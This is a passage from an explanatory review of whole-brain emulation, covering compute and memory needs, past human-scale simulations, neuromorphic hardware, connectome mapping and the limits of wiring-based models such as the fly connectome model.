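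Published estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a mouse brain conflict. The website edition, which Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repository*, list as Version 1, gives 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s, while Version 3 of the full report gives about 0.1 petaFLOP/s. Both give 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. According to the website, the mouse brain has about 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre and a volume of about 440 cubic millimetres, which makes 2.2 × 10¹¹ synapses if the density is similar throughout. Updating each of them 10,000 times a second takes at least 2.2 petaFLOP/s, so the lower figure is too low for a model that updates everything at every step. The full report also says that such a model would need a small cluster of graphics chips, which supports the higher figure because one modern chip can supply 0.1 petaFLOP/s.

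On paper, existing machines are large enough to meet the estimates for a human brain. Providing 10 exaFLOP/s would take about 10,000 H100 chips, and holding 1 to 3 petabytes in memory would take 12,500 to 37,500. Colossus has more than enough chips for both. El Capitan has enough memory, at 5.4 petabytes, but only about a sixth of the required speed. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* identifies a lack of good experimental data as the main barrier to better models, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

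### The memory wall

A chip can only calculate with numbers that have reached its processor, and bandwidth, the amount of data that can move each second, has fallen far behind the speed of calculation. Zanichelli and colleagues take their growth rates from Gholami and colleagues (2024).

| | Growth every two years | Growth over twenty years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Processing speed | 3 times | 59,000 times |
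| Bandwidth between memory and processor | 1.6 times | 110 times |
| Bandwidth between chips | 1.4 times | 29 times |

Engineers call the gap between processor speed and memory speed the memory wall. Memory capacity has also fallen behind. El Capitan has about 42,400 times the processing speed of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004, but only 540 times the memory.

Memory speed severely limits brain simulation because the simulation does so little calculation with each number it fetches. Suppose Colossus ran the human model, with 1 to 3 petabytes spread evenly over 100,000 chips. Each chip would hold 10 to 30 gigabytes. An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes per second from its memory, so reading all its data once would take 3 to 9 milliseconds. It would have to do this for every 0.1-millisecond step, so the simulation would run 30 to 90 times slower than a real brain, even before writing any results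 back. The calculations would take only about a hundredth of a millisecond per step, so the processors would be idle more than 99% of the time.

Traffic between chips slows brain simulations further. A neuron may have thousands of synapses on cells stored elsewhere in the machine, and its spikes have to reach them in time. Zanichelli and colleagues cite Cremonesi and colleagues (2020), who found that memory bandwidth and the delay in sending messages between chips were key bottlenecks for every type of neuron model they examined. These bottlenecks were worst when there were many neurons with many inputs each. Schons likewise blames the connections between chips for the slow pace of a human-scale test on about 14,000 graphics chips.

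Some of this is a software problem. AI companies have spent a decade learning to train one network across thousands of chips. Most computational neuroscientists still work with a single graphics chip or a small cluster, so they have had less reason to develop the same methods.

### Computing only when a spike arrives

The most promising way around the memory wall is event-driven simulation, in which a program updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Carlsmith's lower figures are based on this method. At the brain's average firing rate, a spike reaches a synapse once every 1 to 10 seconds. A program that works in steps of 0.1 milliseconds would update the synapse 10,000 to 100,000 times between spikes.

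Skipping those updates need not make the result less accurate. If a synapse's effect s fades at a known rate, the program can store its value at the last spike, at time t₀, and work out the present value in one calculation:

s(t) = s(t₀) e^−(t − t₀)/τ

Event-driven simulation reduces data movement as well as arithmetic, because the program doesn't have to fetch a synapse's data from memory between spikes.

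The method works less well for detailed neurons. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations have no such shortcut, so in the five-compartment scenario Zanichelli and colleagues still update the neurons at every step. At 250 to 1,000 operations per millisecond for each compartment, 86 billion neurons need about 10¹⁷ to 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, regardless of how active their synapses are. If the total starts at 10 exaFLOP/s, event-driven simulation could therefore cut it by a factor of 25 to 100. Zanichelli and colleagues report a saving of several orders of magnitude for this scenario, which is possible only if the synapses require more than 10 exaFLOP/s without event-driven simulation.

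The same calculation for the mouse's 70 million neurons gives 0.09 to 0.35 petaFLOP/s. This is close to the puzzling 0.1 petaFLOP/s in version 3 of the full report, so that figure probably describes an event-driven model or leaves out most of the computation at synapses.

Keeping track of events also takes computation, and in a large, densely connected network where many neurons fire at once, managing the queue of spikes can cancel out the savings. Most simulation software for graphics chips doesn't support the method well either. Neuromorphic hardware, whose circuits are laid out to work like networks of spiking neurons, is better suited to it. IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014 had room for 1 million neurons and 256 million synapses. Intel's Hala Point system, at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, has room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses.

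Hala Point has about one seventy-fifth of the neurons in a human brain but less than one seven-hundredth of the synapses. Event-driven simulation doesn't help with this shortage, since a machine still has to store every synapse, even the idle ones.

### Chaos and the brain's own noise

Chaos would rule out an exact copy however good the hardware. If the brain is chaotic, as Sandberg and Bostrom think very plausible, a small difference δ₀ between the copy and the original grows roughly as

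δ(t) = δ₀ e^λt

where λ is the rate of growth. The time before the difference reaches some tolerance Δ is (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀). Because of the logarithm, extra precision buys very little. If differences grew tenfold every 50 milliseconds, for example, a copy that started out accurate to one part in a million would lose track of the original after about 0.3 seconds. Making it a million times more accurate would add only another 0.3 seconds.

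Sandberg and Bostrom's weaker test, which requires only that errors stay below the brain's own noise, avoids this problem because the original brain is unpredictable too. Even if it could start twice from the same state, it would not do exactly the same thing both times. Similarly, a weather forecast for a particular day a month ahead is nearly worthless, but a good model can still get the typical weather for the season right.

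This answers the objection for small random errors, but it is less convincing for errors that all go in the same direction. If every inhibitory synapse in a model were slightly too weak, the error at any one synapse might be well below the noise, yet together the errors could push the whole network into something like a seizure. A modeller therefore has to check the behaviour of the whole system as well as the accuracy of its parts. Zanichelli and colleagues describe setting the standard by repeating the same trial with a living animal and measuring how much the results vary. An emulation passes if its results differ from the animal's by no more than that amount.

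A machine that only needs to be intelligent can meet an even looser standard, since it doesn't have to match any particular brain. Noise also limits how much precision is useful, because calculating a voltage to fifteen decimal places is pointless when the real one fluctuates in the third.

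## How large and how fast brain simulations have run

Several teams have run simulations with about as many neurons as a human brain, but all the speeds they published were far below a brain's. The usual measure is the slowdown factor, the number of seconds a computer needs to simulate one second of brain activity, so a factor of 1 means real time.

### Human-scale runs

The cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, contains about 80% of the brain's neurons. In 2020, Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki simulated a human-scale cerebellum of 68 billion point neurons on Japan's K computer. The simulation used all 82,944 of the machine's nodes (the individual computers that make it up) and ran 578 times slower than real time. It produced plausible activity for a reflex in which the eyes follow a moving scene. The cerebellum is easier to simulate than its number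 of neurons suggests, because most of them are tiny cells with only about four inputs each.

Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, described a whole-brain model with 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, run on 14,012 graphics chips (GPUs). They gave each neuron an average of 1,000 inputs, or 100 in the cerebellum. Those averages imply about 24 trillion connections, half the published total, perhaps because the total counts two types of receptor at each connection. By either count, the model has far fewer synapses than a real brain, which has 100 trillion or more.

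The simulation ran more slowly when its neurons fired more often. It was 65 times slower than real time at an average firing rate of about 7 Hz, 78.8 times slower at 15 Hz and 118.8 times slower at 30 Hz. All of these rates are well above Carlsmith's estimate of 0.1 to 1 Hz for a real brain, but a straight line through the three results suggests that the simulation would still be nearly 50 times slower than real time at 1 Hz. Most of the delay at low rates therefore comes from work the computers do whether or not neurons fire. The time step was 1 millisecond, ten times the usual length, and a shorter step would probably slow the simulation further.

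Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) roughly doubled the number of synapses to 100 trillion in *CerebroSim*, again with 86 billion point neurons. They used 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The program averaged 24.44 petaFLOP/s, about 1% of the nodes' theoretical maximum, as expected given the memory wall. The main part of the run took nearly 50 minutes, but Feng and colleagues don't say how much brain activity it covered, so its slowdown factor is unknown.

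### Wiring drawn from statistics

None of these human-scale models copies the wiring of a real brain. Lu and colleagues used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of a member of their own team, which divide the brain into small blocks called voxels. They assigned neurons to each voxel in proportion to its grey matter, with an average of about 830,000 per voxel of cortex. They then used a second type of scan, which tracks water diffusing along nerve fibres, to estimate how likely neurons in one voxel were to connect to neurons in another. The software picked individual connections at random using those probabilities.

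The scans can't show which way a fibre carries signals or where its synapses are. Feng and colleagues used much the same method, with about 870,000 neurons per voxel of cortex. Both models therefore contain real information about which regions are connected, but none about which neurons are. Neither is even a minimal emulation by Zanichelli and colleagues' definition, which requires an accurate connectome.

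Because its wiring is random, CerebroSim can save memory by discarding synapses and generating the same ones again when a neuron fires. It does this by restarting a random-number generator from the same point. In a test on 0.78% of the brain's regions, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 21.8% of the original. Regenerating synapses wouldn't work for the connections of a real brain, which someone would have to map and store, or for synapses that learn, since the generator can only reproduce their original strengths. CerebroSim has no plasticity because Feng and colleagues think there is too little biological evidence to set its rules for a whole brain.

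Evidence that the models behave like brains is limited. Lu and colleagues adjusted synapse strengths until the model matched the volunteer's functional MRI (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of activity. At rest, the average correlation between the model's signal and the volunteer's was 0.93, but the same scans had guided the adjustments. They also fitted a smaller network, then drew the settings for the 86-billion-neuron version at random from the fitted ranges.

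In a harder test, Lu and colleagues had the volunteer look at 30 pictures and rate how pleasant they were. They used his fMRI to work out an input that would reproduce the activity in a visual region of his brain, and fed that, rather than the pictures, into the same region of the model. The correlation between the model's activity and the volunteer's was above 0.98 in that region, but averaged only 0.53 across the whole brain. Ratings predicted from the model's activity had a correlation of 0.575 with his real ones. The model therefore passed some useful information from the visual region to others, but this is far from seeing a picture and judging it.

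Feng and colleagues show the spikes of 5,638 neurons in a normal and an epileptic version of CerebroSim. The two patterns differ in ways the researchers consider consistent with epilepsy. They acknowledge an "apparent mismatch" between the output of spiking simulations and fMRI, which they hope better models of blood flow will resolve.

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Other projects have simulated fewer neurons in more detail. The Blue Brain Project began in Switzerland on 1 July 2005. According to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), it aimed to simulate one column of a rat's cortex down to its ion channels. In 2009 its founder, Henry Markram, said publicly that it was possible to build a human brain within ten years.

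Blue Brain achieved the first aim and went beyond a single column. A 2024 release models part of a rat's cortex with 4.2 million multi-compartment neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. It has about one neuron for every 20,000 in a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the model's response to simulated whisker movements matched recordings from animals on a timescale of milliseconds. It also reproduced the results of experiments in which researchers switched off selected neurons.

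This wiring was also statistical. The software placed model neurons of 60 shapes in a virtual block of tissue, connected them where their branches came close together, and removed the excess connections until the density of synapses looked right. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that the resulting brain is realistic only in a statistical sense. Zanichelli and colleagues add that some of the recordings used to check the model came from parts of the cortex other than the one modelled.

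Markram also helped found the European Union's Human Brain Project, a ten-year programme that started in 2013 with a planned budget of about €1 billion. One of its stated goals was to simulate the whole human brain. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its direction and management, and the project later concentrated on shared tools and data. It ended in 2023 without a working simulation of a human brain, but it left software and machines that researchers still use. For example, Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Human Brain Project* describes two pilot supercomputers that the project's scientists tested with NEST, a program for simulating networks of spiking neurons.

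### The mouse cortex and the plan for JUPITER

In 2025, a Japanese and American team simulated a whole mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer. Feng and colleagues report that the model had 9 million biophysically detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses, and ran on 145,728 nodes. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*, it covers 86 connected regions and uses the Allen Institute's data on cell types and connections. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the model, called it a technical milestone that shows much larger models are achievable. If computation grows in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating a human brain at that level of detail would need nearly 10,000 times as much.

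The group at Jülich in Germany uses simpler model neurons. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) simulated 32 vision-related areas of a macaque monkey's cortex, each represented by a patch of one square millimetre, about 15 times slower than real time. They checked the model's spike statistics against those from an earlier version of their program, which shows that the new code works but not that the model resembles a monkey's brain.

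The largest network Golosio and colleagues ran had 230 million randomly connected neurons on 1,024 GPUs. They estimate that JUPITER, a supercomputer at Jülich, could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about the scale of the human cortex. Futurism's *Computer Brain* reported that the team had already shown such a network running on JUPITER, but the paper only extrapolates to that size. To estimate the needs of larger networks, the team had four GPUs build their share of a network without building the rest. This measures memory use and construction time, but not how fast the full model would run, because no spikes travel through the network.

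*4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (2026) gives the JUPITER supercomputer's measured speed as 1 exaFLOP/s, fifth in the world in June 2026.

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Machine | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cerebellum, 2020 | 68 billion | – | Point | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 578 |
| Human brain, Lu and colleagues | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 118.8 |
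| Human brain, Feng and colleagues | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | Not stated |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Biophysically detailed | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | – |
| Macaque visual areas, Golosio and colleagues | 4.1 million | 24.2 billion | Point | 32 GPUs | 15 |
| Random network, Golosio and colleagues | 230 million | 2.6 trillion | Point | Leonardo, 1,024 GPUs | – |

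### Why more machines don't guarantee more speed

Adding machines also adds traffic between them, and the messages that carry spikes are too small to send efficiently. In CerebroSim they average 357 bytes, while the links between nodes work best with packets of several thousand bytes, so the program bundles spikes heading in the same direction.

CerebroSim also exploits the time a real spike takes to travel along an axon. Its messages have an average delay of about 76 time steps, so the program can send them while it calculates the next few steps. Feng and colleagues report that their communication method made the whole simulation 59% to 262% faster than a standard method did. When they expanded the machine from 144 nodes to 18,432 and enlarged the model with it, the main simulation kept 91% of its efficiency.

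That result depends on the software and the simulated network. *A Unified Intermediate Representation and Execution Architecture* (2026) reports a similar test on up to 30 ordinary computers, using eight processor cores in each. Simulating 0.1 seconds of activity took 237 seconds on three computers, and 667 seconds on 30 computers with a simulated network ten times larger. The larger simulation ran nearly 6,700 times slower than real time. According to the paper, adding machines would not be enough to establish that simulating 86 billion neurons is feasible.

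Small models can run much faster. A common benchmark is a model of about 77,000 neurons, representing one square millimetre of cortex. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) cites a system called neuroAIx that ran this model 20 times faster than real time. Nobody has shown even real-time simulation at anything like human scale.

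### Neuromorphic hardware and energy

Neuromorphic chips get around the memory wall by moving less data. Each chip has many small cores, which store their own neurons and synapses beside the circuits that update them. When a neuron fires, its core sends a short message with the neuron's address to the cores that hold its targets. Those cores look up the relevant synapses and update their neurons. A core that receives no messages does little computation, so it uses little energy. However, memory takes up space on the chip, which limits the number of synapses.

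Designs differ in how specialised they are. Intel's Hala Point has digital circuits designed for spiking neurons. SpiNNaker2, which grew out of work at Manchester and Dresden, uses large numbers of small general-purpose processors, so it can run many kinds of neuron model. Some newer chips calculate inside the memory itself. Chik (2026), in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*, describes one such chip, which its developers say can model complex brain structures in real time. The developers also claim the speedup of up to 478 times, which is relative to Nvidia's A100, an older chip.

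Intel gives Hala Point a maximum power of 2,600 watts. Darwin Monkey, which Zhejiang University in China announced in 2025, has over 2 billion neurons and uses about 2,000 watts, according to the university. Both use about a hundred times as much power as a human brain. Scaling them up to the size of a brain gives the following figures:

| | Hala Point | Darwin Monkey | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
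| Neurons | 1.15 billion | 2 billion | 86 billion |
| Synapses | 128 billion | 100 billion | 100 to 1,000 trillion |
| Power | 2,600 W | 2,000 W | 20 W |
| Power at 86 billion neurons | 190 kW | 86 kW | 20 W |
| Power at 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses | 2 to 20 MW | 2 to 20 MW | 20 W |

The last row is the better guide, because these machines fall furthest short of the brain in synapses. A human-scale machine would use 20 megawatts, a million times as much power as a brain.

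GPUs use even more energy, because a slower simulation draws power for longer. If each of the 14,012 GPUs in Lu and colleagues' run drew 300 watts, the total would be 4.2 megawatts, and simulating one second of brain activity would take 270 to 500 million joules. A neuromorphic machine drawing 20 megawatts and running in real time would use 20 million joules, and a brain uses 20 joules.

No neuromorphic machine has run a human-scale brain model, and none of these three is large enough to. Intel says Hala Point isn't intended for neuroscience, and Sandia National Laboratories uses it for computing research. In 2025 Sandia also received a SpiNNaker2 system that can hold about 150 to 180 million neurons. Zhejiang University says Darwin Monkey has run a language model and preliminary simulations of animal brains, including those of a mouse and a macaque. The number of neurons a machine can hold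 is a poor guide to how closely such a simulation resembles the animal's brain.

### Real time and a body

A scientist studying epilepsy can wait two minutes for one second of simulated brain activity, but a robot has to react as events happen. A reaction that takes a person 0.1 seconds would take Lu and colleagues' model about 6.5 to 12 seconds, and the K computer's cerebellum simulation nearly a minute. If a robot tripped and hit the ground one second later, Lu and colleagues' model would have simulated only 8 to 15 milliseconds of brain activity during the fall, which is hardly enough for a signal to get from the senses to the muscles.

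A computer controlling a robot also needs more than a high average speed. It has to finish every step on time, even when something sudden happens and many neurons fire at once. Lu and colleagues' model took almost twice as long to run when its neurons fired at 30 Hz as when they fired at 7 Hz.

A virtual body avoids the problem of a brain simulation running slower than real time, because the program can slow the virtual world to match. But at 65 to 119 times slower than real time, a machine that learned as a child does, as Bostrom proposed, would still need 1,300 to 2,400 years to gain twenty years of experience.

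## From a wiring diagram to a working model

The human-scale simulations filled in most of their wiring from statistics. To copy a brain, researchers would have to find its actual connections and work out what each one does. That takes eight steps: record the living brain, preserve and slice it, image the slices, trace the neurons from slice to slice, proofread the tracing, assign numbers to the model's neurons and synapses, run the model, and check it against the animal. Nobody has completed all eight for any animal, not even for a worm with 300 neurons.

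### Recording, slicing and tracing

Recording has to come first because the next step kills the animal. The main method is calcium imaging. Researchers alter an animal's genes so that its neurons make a protein that glows when calcium flows into an active cell, then film the glow through a microscope. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, one film can cover tens of thousands of neurons, or up to a million in a mouse, but usually at only 1 to 30 frames a second. That is too slow to catch individual spikes in many neurons. Electrodes can catch them, but from a few thousand cells at most. A newer method films voltage directly. It has followed 25,000 to 33,000 neurons at more than 200 frames a second, but only in one zebrafish. No method has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once.

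Researchers then preserve the brain's structure with chemicals and cut it into slices, often tens of nanometres thick. (A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre.) The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap at a synapse is 20 to 30. An ordinary light microscope blurs anything smaller than about 250 nanometres, so nearly all connectomes come from electron microscopes.

Software traces each neuron through the stack of images. An axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 slices, each 20 nanometres thick, and a mistake in any one of them can spoil the result. The software may break one neuron into two, or join two neurons into one, which gives the model connections the brain never had. People have to find and correct these errors.

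Proofreading is the biggest bottleneck, although it has become much faster. In 2018, reconstructing a fly neuron took an average of 11.2 hours of human work. FlyWire, the project that published the first complete connectome of an adult fly's brain in 2024, cut this to about 19 minutes. Its map has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, and took 33 person-years to proofread. Mammalian neurons are harder to proofread because they are larger and have more complicated shapes. Correcting just the nearby branches of one axon in the mouse cortex can take 40 hours.

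Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the full cost of mapping each neuron, adjusted for inflation, fell from $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. The worm team spent 15 years on its map, published in 1986, and traced neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens.

### Progress from worm to human

| | Neurons | Widest recording of activity | Wiring map | Example of a model |
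|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | About half the neurons, 1.7 frames per second | About ten complete maps | 136 neurons, zigzag crawling |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Over 70,000 neurons, 1 frame per second | Whole brain traced by software, proofreading unfinished in 2025 | About 3,000 neurons that control eye position |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain at 28 frames per second, without separating every cell | Complete for both sexes | Over 127,000 neurons, feeding and grooming |
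| Mouse | 70 million | Up to 1 million neurons, 2 frames per second | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | About 100 neurons, with electrodes | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Whole brain, with statistical wiring |

The newest complete map is of a male fly. Google and the Janelia Research Campus, an American biology institute, announced it in September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that it contains over 166,000 neurons. FlyWire had mapped only a female's brain. The male map also includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which has about 33,000 neurons and carries commands to the muscles. A modeller can therefore follow a signal from the eye to the leg within one animal.

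The MICrONS consortium mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex containing about 120,000 neurons, in which software detected 523 million synapses. The team had already filmed the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the same mouse's visual cortex, so researchers can compare what a cell did with how it was connected. Such paired data are very rare. By January 2025, proofreaders had corrected just over 1,700 of the axons.

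The largest human sample, also about a cubic millimetre, comes from temporal cortex that surgeons removed from a patient with epilepsy. Software identified about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses in it, but people had proofread only 104 of the cells when Shapson-Coe and colleagues released the data in 2024.

### What scanning a human brain would take

Jefferis and colleagues (2023), whom Zanichelli and colleagues cite, estimated that imaging a whole human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel. The number is easy to check. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, and at a resolution of 10 nanometres each cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ voxels. The fastest microscopes scan with 91 beams at once and average 100 to 200 million voxels a second, allowing for stoppages. At the higher speed, ten years (3.2 × 10⁸ seconds)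 of scanning would take:

1.2 × 10²¹ voxels ÷ (2 × 10⁸ × 3.2 × 10⁸) ≈ 19,000 microscopes

At the lower speed it would take about 38,000. Advanced instruments cost $0.5 million to $10 million each, so 30,000 of them would cost $15 billion to $300 billion.

The images would fill about 2.4 zettabytes at two bytes per voxel, roughly 15% of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025. That problem looks solvable, since one compression method has shrunk such images 128-fold without harming the tracing. The same compression would reduce the total to about 19 exabytes (a zettabyte is 1,000 exabytes).

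Human labour is a worse problem. At $100 per neuron, mapping 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. In 2025, Januszewski and colleagues reported that an AI system called PATHFINDER made proofreading 84 times faster on high-quality images. Even if the whole cost fell 84-fold, it would still be about $100 billion.

Another way to reduce proofreading is to label the neurons. E11 Bio, a research organisation, uses viruses to make each neuron produce its own combination of up to 18 proteins, which act as a barcode. If a traced axon breaks off, software can look for the same barcode across the gap. In a test on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, the barcodes made automatic tracing eight times more accurate. To label a whole brain, the viruses would have to reach nearly every neuron, which they can't yet do.

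### A fly brain with one adjustable number

Shiu and colleagues (2024) asked how much of a fly's behaviour they could predict from wiring alone, or nearly alone. Their model, published in *Nature*, includes over 127,000 neurons from the FlyWire map. All are leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, and all have the same resting voltage, threshold, time constant and synaptic delay. They differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other cells. The effect of neuron j on neuron i is

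w_ij = W × s_j × n_ij

where n_ij is the number of synapses from j to i. The sign s_j is +1 if j excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them, and comes from an earlier study's predictions of which neurotransmitter each neuron releases. W is a constant for the whole brain. A neuron with 20 synapses onto a target therefore has four times the effect of a neuron with five, whatever kinds of cell they are.

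Shiu and colleagues fitted only one number, W, using a well-studied feeding circuit. In this circuit, neurons that sense sugar lead to MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthpart. The researchers adjusted W until MN9 fired at about 80% of its maximum rate when they made the sugar neurons fire at 100 Hz, and then kept W fixed.

To make a prediction, the researchers switched on a group of sensory neurons in the model and watched which other neurons fired. They did this for neurons that taste sugar, water or bitter substances, and for neurons in the antenna that detect its movement and trigger grooming. They compared the results with calcium imaging in real flies. They also silenced neurons in the model to see which ones a response depended on, and checked these predictions in flies with the same neurons genetically silenced. Finally, they used light to switch on particular neurons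 in living flies and checked whether the flies behaved as the model predicted. The work suggested that a little-understood group of taste neurons, named Ir94e after a gene they use, inhibits feeding.

Zanichelli and colleagues, whose report Shiu co-wrote, put the model's accuracy at 91% across 164 experimental predictions, though it is often quoted as 95%. Those predictions were mostly about which neurons take part in feeding and grooming, so neither figure measures how much of a fly's behavior the model reproduces or how accurately its neurons fire.

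The result is still impressive. Shiu and colleagues set W using the feeding circuit, so their feeding tests are not wholly independent of the fitting. But a single number can't store the answers to 164 questions, so most of the information must have come from the wiring and the signs.

However, these circuits were favourable choices. Both lead from a known sense organ to a known movement, and the tests required no learning or memory. The model's neurons are also silent until the experimenter activates some of them, whereas a living brain is always active. Inhibition has no visible effect on a cell that is already silent, so the model can miss some of what inhibitory neurons do. Zanichelli and colleagues say nobody has yet built a whole-brain fly model in which every neuron is active at its natural resting level.

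Within days of the male map's release, programmers posted videos of virtual flies playing Doom, Super Mario 64 and the rhythm game Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demos whose code he could find and concluded that most don't show a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had been trained on one song, made little use of what it saw and couldn't play others. Some programmers had added a flexible trainable program on top of the connectome, and others had used training to change the connectome itself. In these cases, Mineault writes, "the connectome is beside the point". With enough training, a network can learn a game with almost any wiring, so we learn little about flies from its success.

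### What the wiring leaves out

According to Mineault, a connectome doesn't record the strength of each synapse, the total current it passes, the delay before the signal arrives or the electrical properties of each cell. Shiu and colleagues had to assume that all of these were the same everywhere, apart from the sign of each synapse (whether it excites or inhibits).

Electron microscopes can't easily supply the missing values because they show shapes much better than molecules. A synapse's strength depends partly on its receptors, and a neuron's response to current depends on its ion channels. Existing maps also often miss gap junctions, which let current pass directly from one neuron to another, because the junctions are only about 2 nanometres wide and hard to see. Shiu and colleagues left them out because FlyWire had no data on them.

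Neuromodulators are another problem, because they can drift to cells that have no synapse with the cell that released them. Shiu and colleagues treated dopamine and serotonin as simple excitatory signals. In the worm, researchers have identified 461 pairings between a neuropeptide and a receptor that responds to it. These pairings form a second, chemical network in addition to the wiring.

Randi and colleagues (2023) used optogenetics, which makes neurons sensitive to light, to activate neurons in the worm's head while filming the others. They tested 23,433 pairs of neurons and found that signals often spread differently from what the wiring predicted, because some travelled outside the synapses.

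A connectome also shows one animal at one moment. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, as many as 40% to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. The worms still behave much alike, so a model of a typical worm may not need every connection to be right, though nobody knows which differences are harmless.

### Inferring function from structure

One proposal is to learn how structure relates to function in small animals, and then apply what is learned to large ones. Researchers would record and stimulate the neurons of a worm, fish or fly, map the same animal's brain, and train software to predict each neuron's behaviour from its shape, connections and molecules. For a mouse or a human, they would have a complete map but few recordings, and the software would predict the behaviour of the neurons they had not recorded.

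Zanichelli and colleagues favour this plan because physics limits recording much more than mapping. Light scatters in living tissue, so microscopes can distinguish single cells in a mouse only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Mapping uses slices of a preserved brain, so the scanning can take as long as necessary. The plan's weak point is its assumption that a rule learned in a fly or a fish would also hold in a mammal. Researchers could check this in small pieces of mouse cortex, like the MICrONS sample, but not in deep regions where they can't film the cells.

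The plan needs molecular labels as well as wiring, and expansion microscopy can provide both. Researchers soak brain tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls the tissue apart evenly, until the synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope. Tavakoli and colleagues (2025) expanded mouse tissue about 16-fold and traced its neurons as accurately as the best electron microscopy does. In the same sample, they labelled proteins that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses, and a protein that marks gap junctions between astrocytes, a type of glia. Their microscope scanned about 17 million voxels a second, roughly a tenth of the speed of the best electron microscopes, but it was a fairly cheap, standard model.

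Researchers can estimate some properties from shape alone. Cook and colleagues (2019) estimated the strengths of worm synapses from the number of slices each one spanned. Tavakoli and colleagues trained a network to predict from the structural image where certain synaptic proteins would be, which could reduce the staining needed for a large map.

Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) used a known task to find the missing numbers. They built a model of about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system, with wiring from partial connectomes, and trained it to detect motion in clips from an animated film. Training adjusted each cell type's time constant and resting voltage, and the strength of a synapse between each pair of types, but the connections and their signs stayed fixed. The trained neurons developed several properties that biologists had already measured in flies, such as responding to movement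 in one direction. The model performed much worse when the team gave it the wrong signs or wiring.

This method depends on knowing what a circuit is for. Biologists have good reason to think this part of the fly's brain detects motion, but nobody could specify the task for most of a human brain. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), sees promise in models like these, but says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* (2026) that the challenge is to extend them to a whole brain when nobody knows exactly what most of its circuits do.

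### Would wiring and molecular labels be enough?

The fly is the best evidence for the view that a sufficiently detailed map could be turned into a working brain. Shiu and colleagues built their model with no molecular labels beyond predicted neurotransmitters and ignored nearly everything that makes one neuron different from another, yet most of their predictions were right. Adding receptors, ion channels and gap junctions should improve the model.

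But flies may be an unusually easy case. Mineault notes that their brains are similar from fly to fly and that the wiring drives their function, whereas much of the function of the mammalian cortex comes from learning. If learning works largely by changing the strengths of synapses, counting synapses will miss more in a mouse than in a fly.

Sceptics point out that researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986 and still can't emulate the animal. Davy Deng, a doctoral student in Ed Boyden's laboratory at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that this failure shows a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. He wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and imaging of the whole worm as it behaves.

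The worm's history is a strong argument against relying on wiring alone, but it doesn't show whether wiring plus molecular labels would be enough, because nobody has a complete map of that kind for any animal. The worm is also an awkward test because many of its neurons send smoothly varying signals instead of spikes, it relies heavily on chemical signals outside synapses, and researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few of its cells. A fly could be easier to emulate than a worm, even though it has several hundred times as many neurons.

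According to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*, a 2026 review led by Warwick's Ruohan Zhang proposes a "measurement-defined emulation scale". The scale ranks a brain model by the measurements behind it rather than by its number of neurons. The criteria include how fine and complete the measurements are and whether they can be updated as the brain changes. The 86 billion neurons in Lu and colleagues' model would count for little on this scale, because the scans that shaped the model could not distinguish individual neurons.

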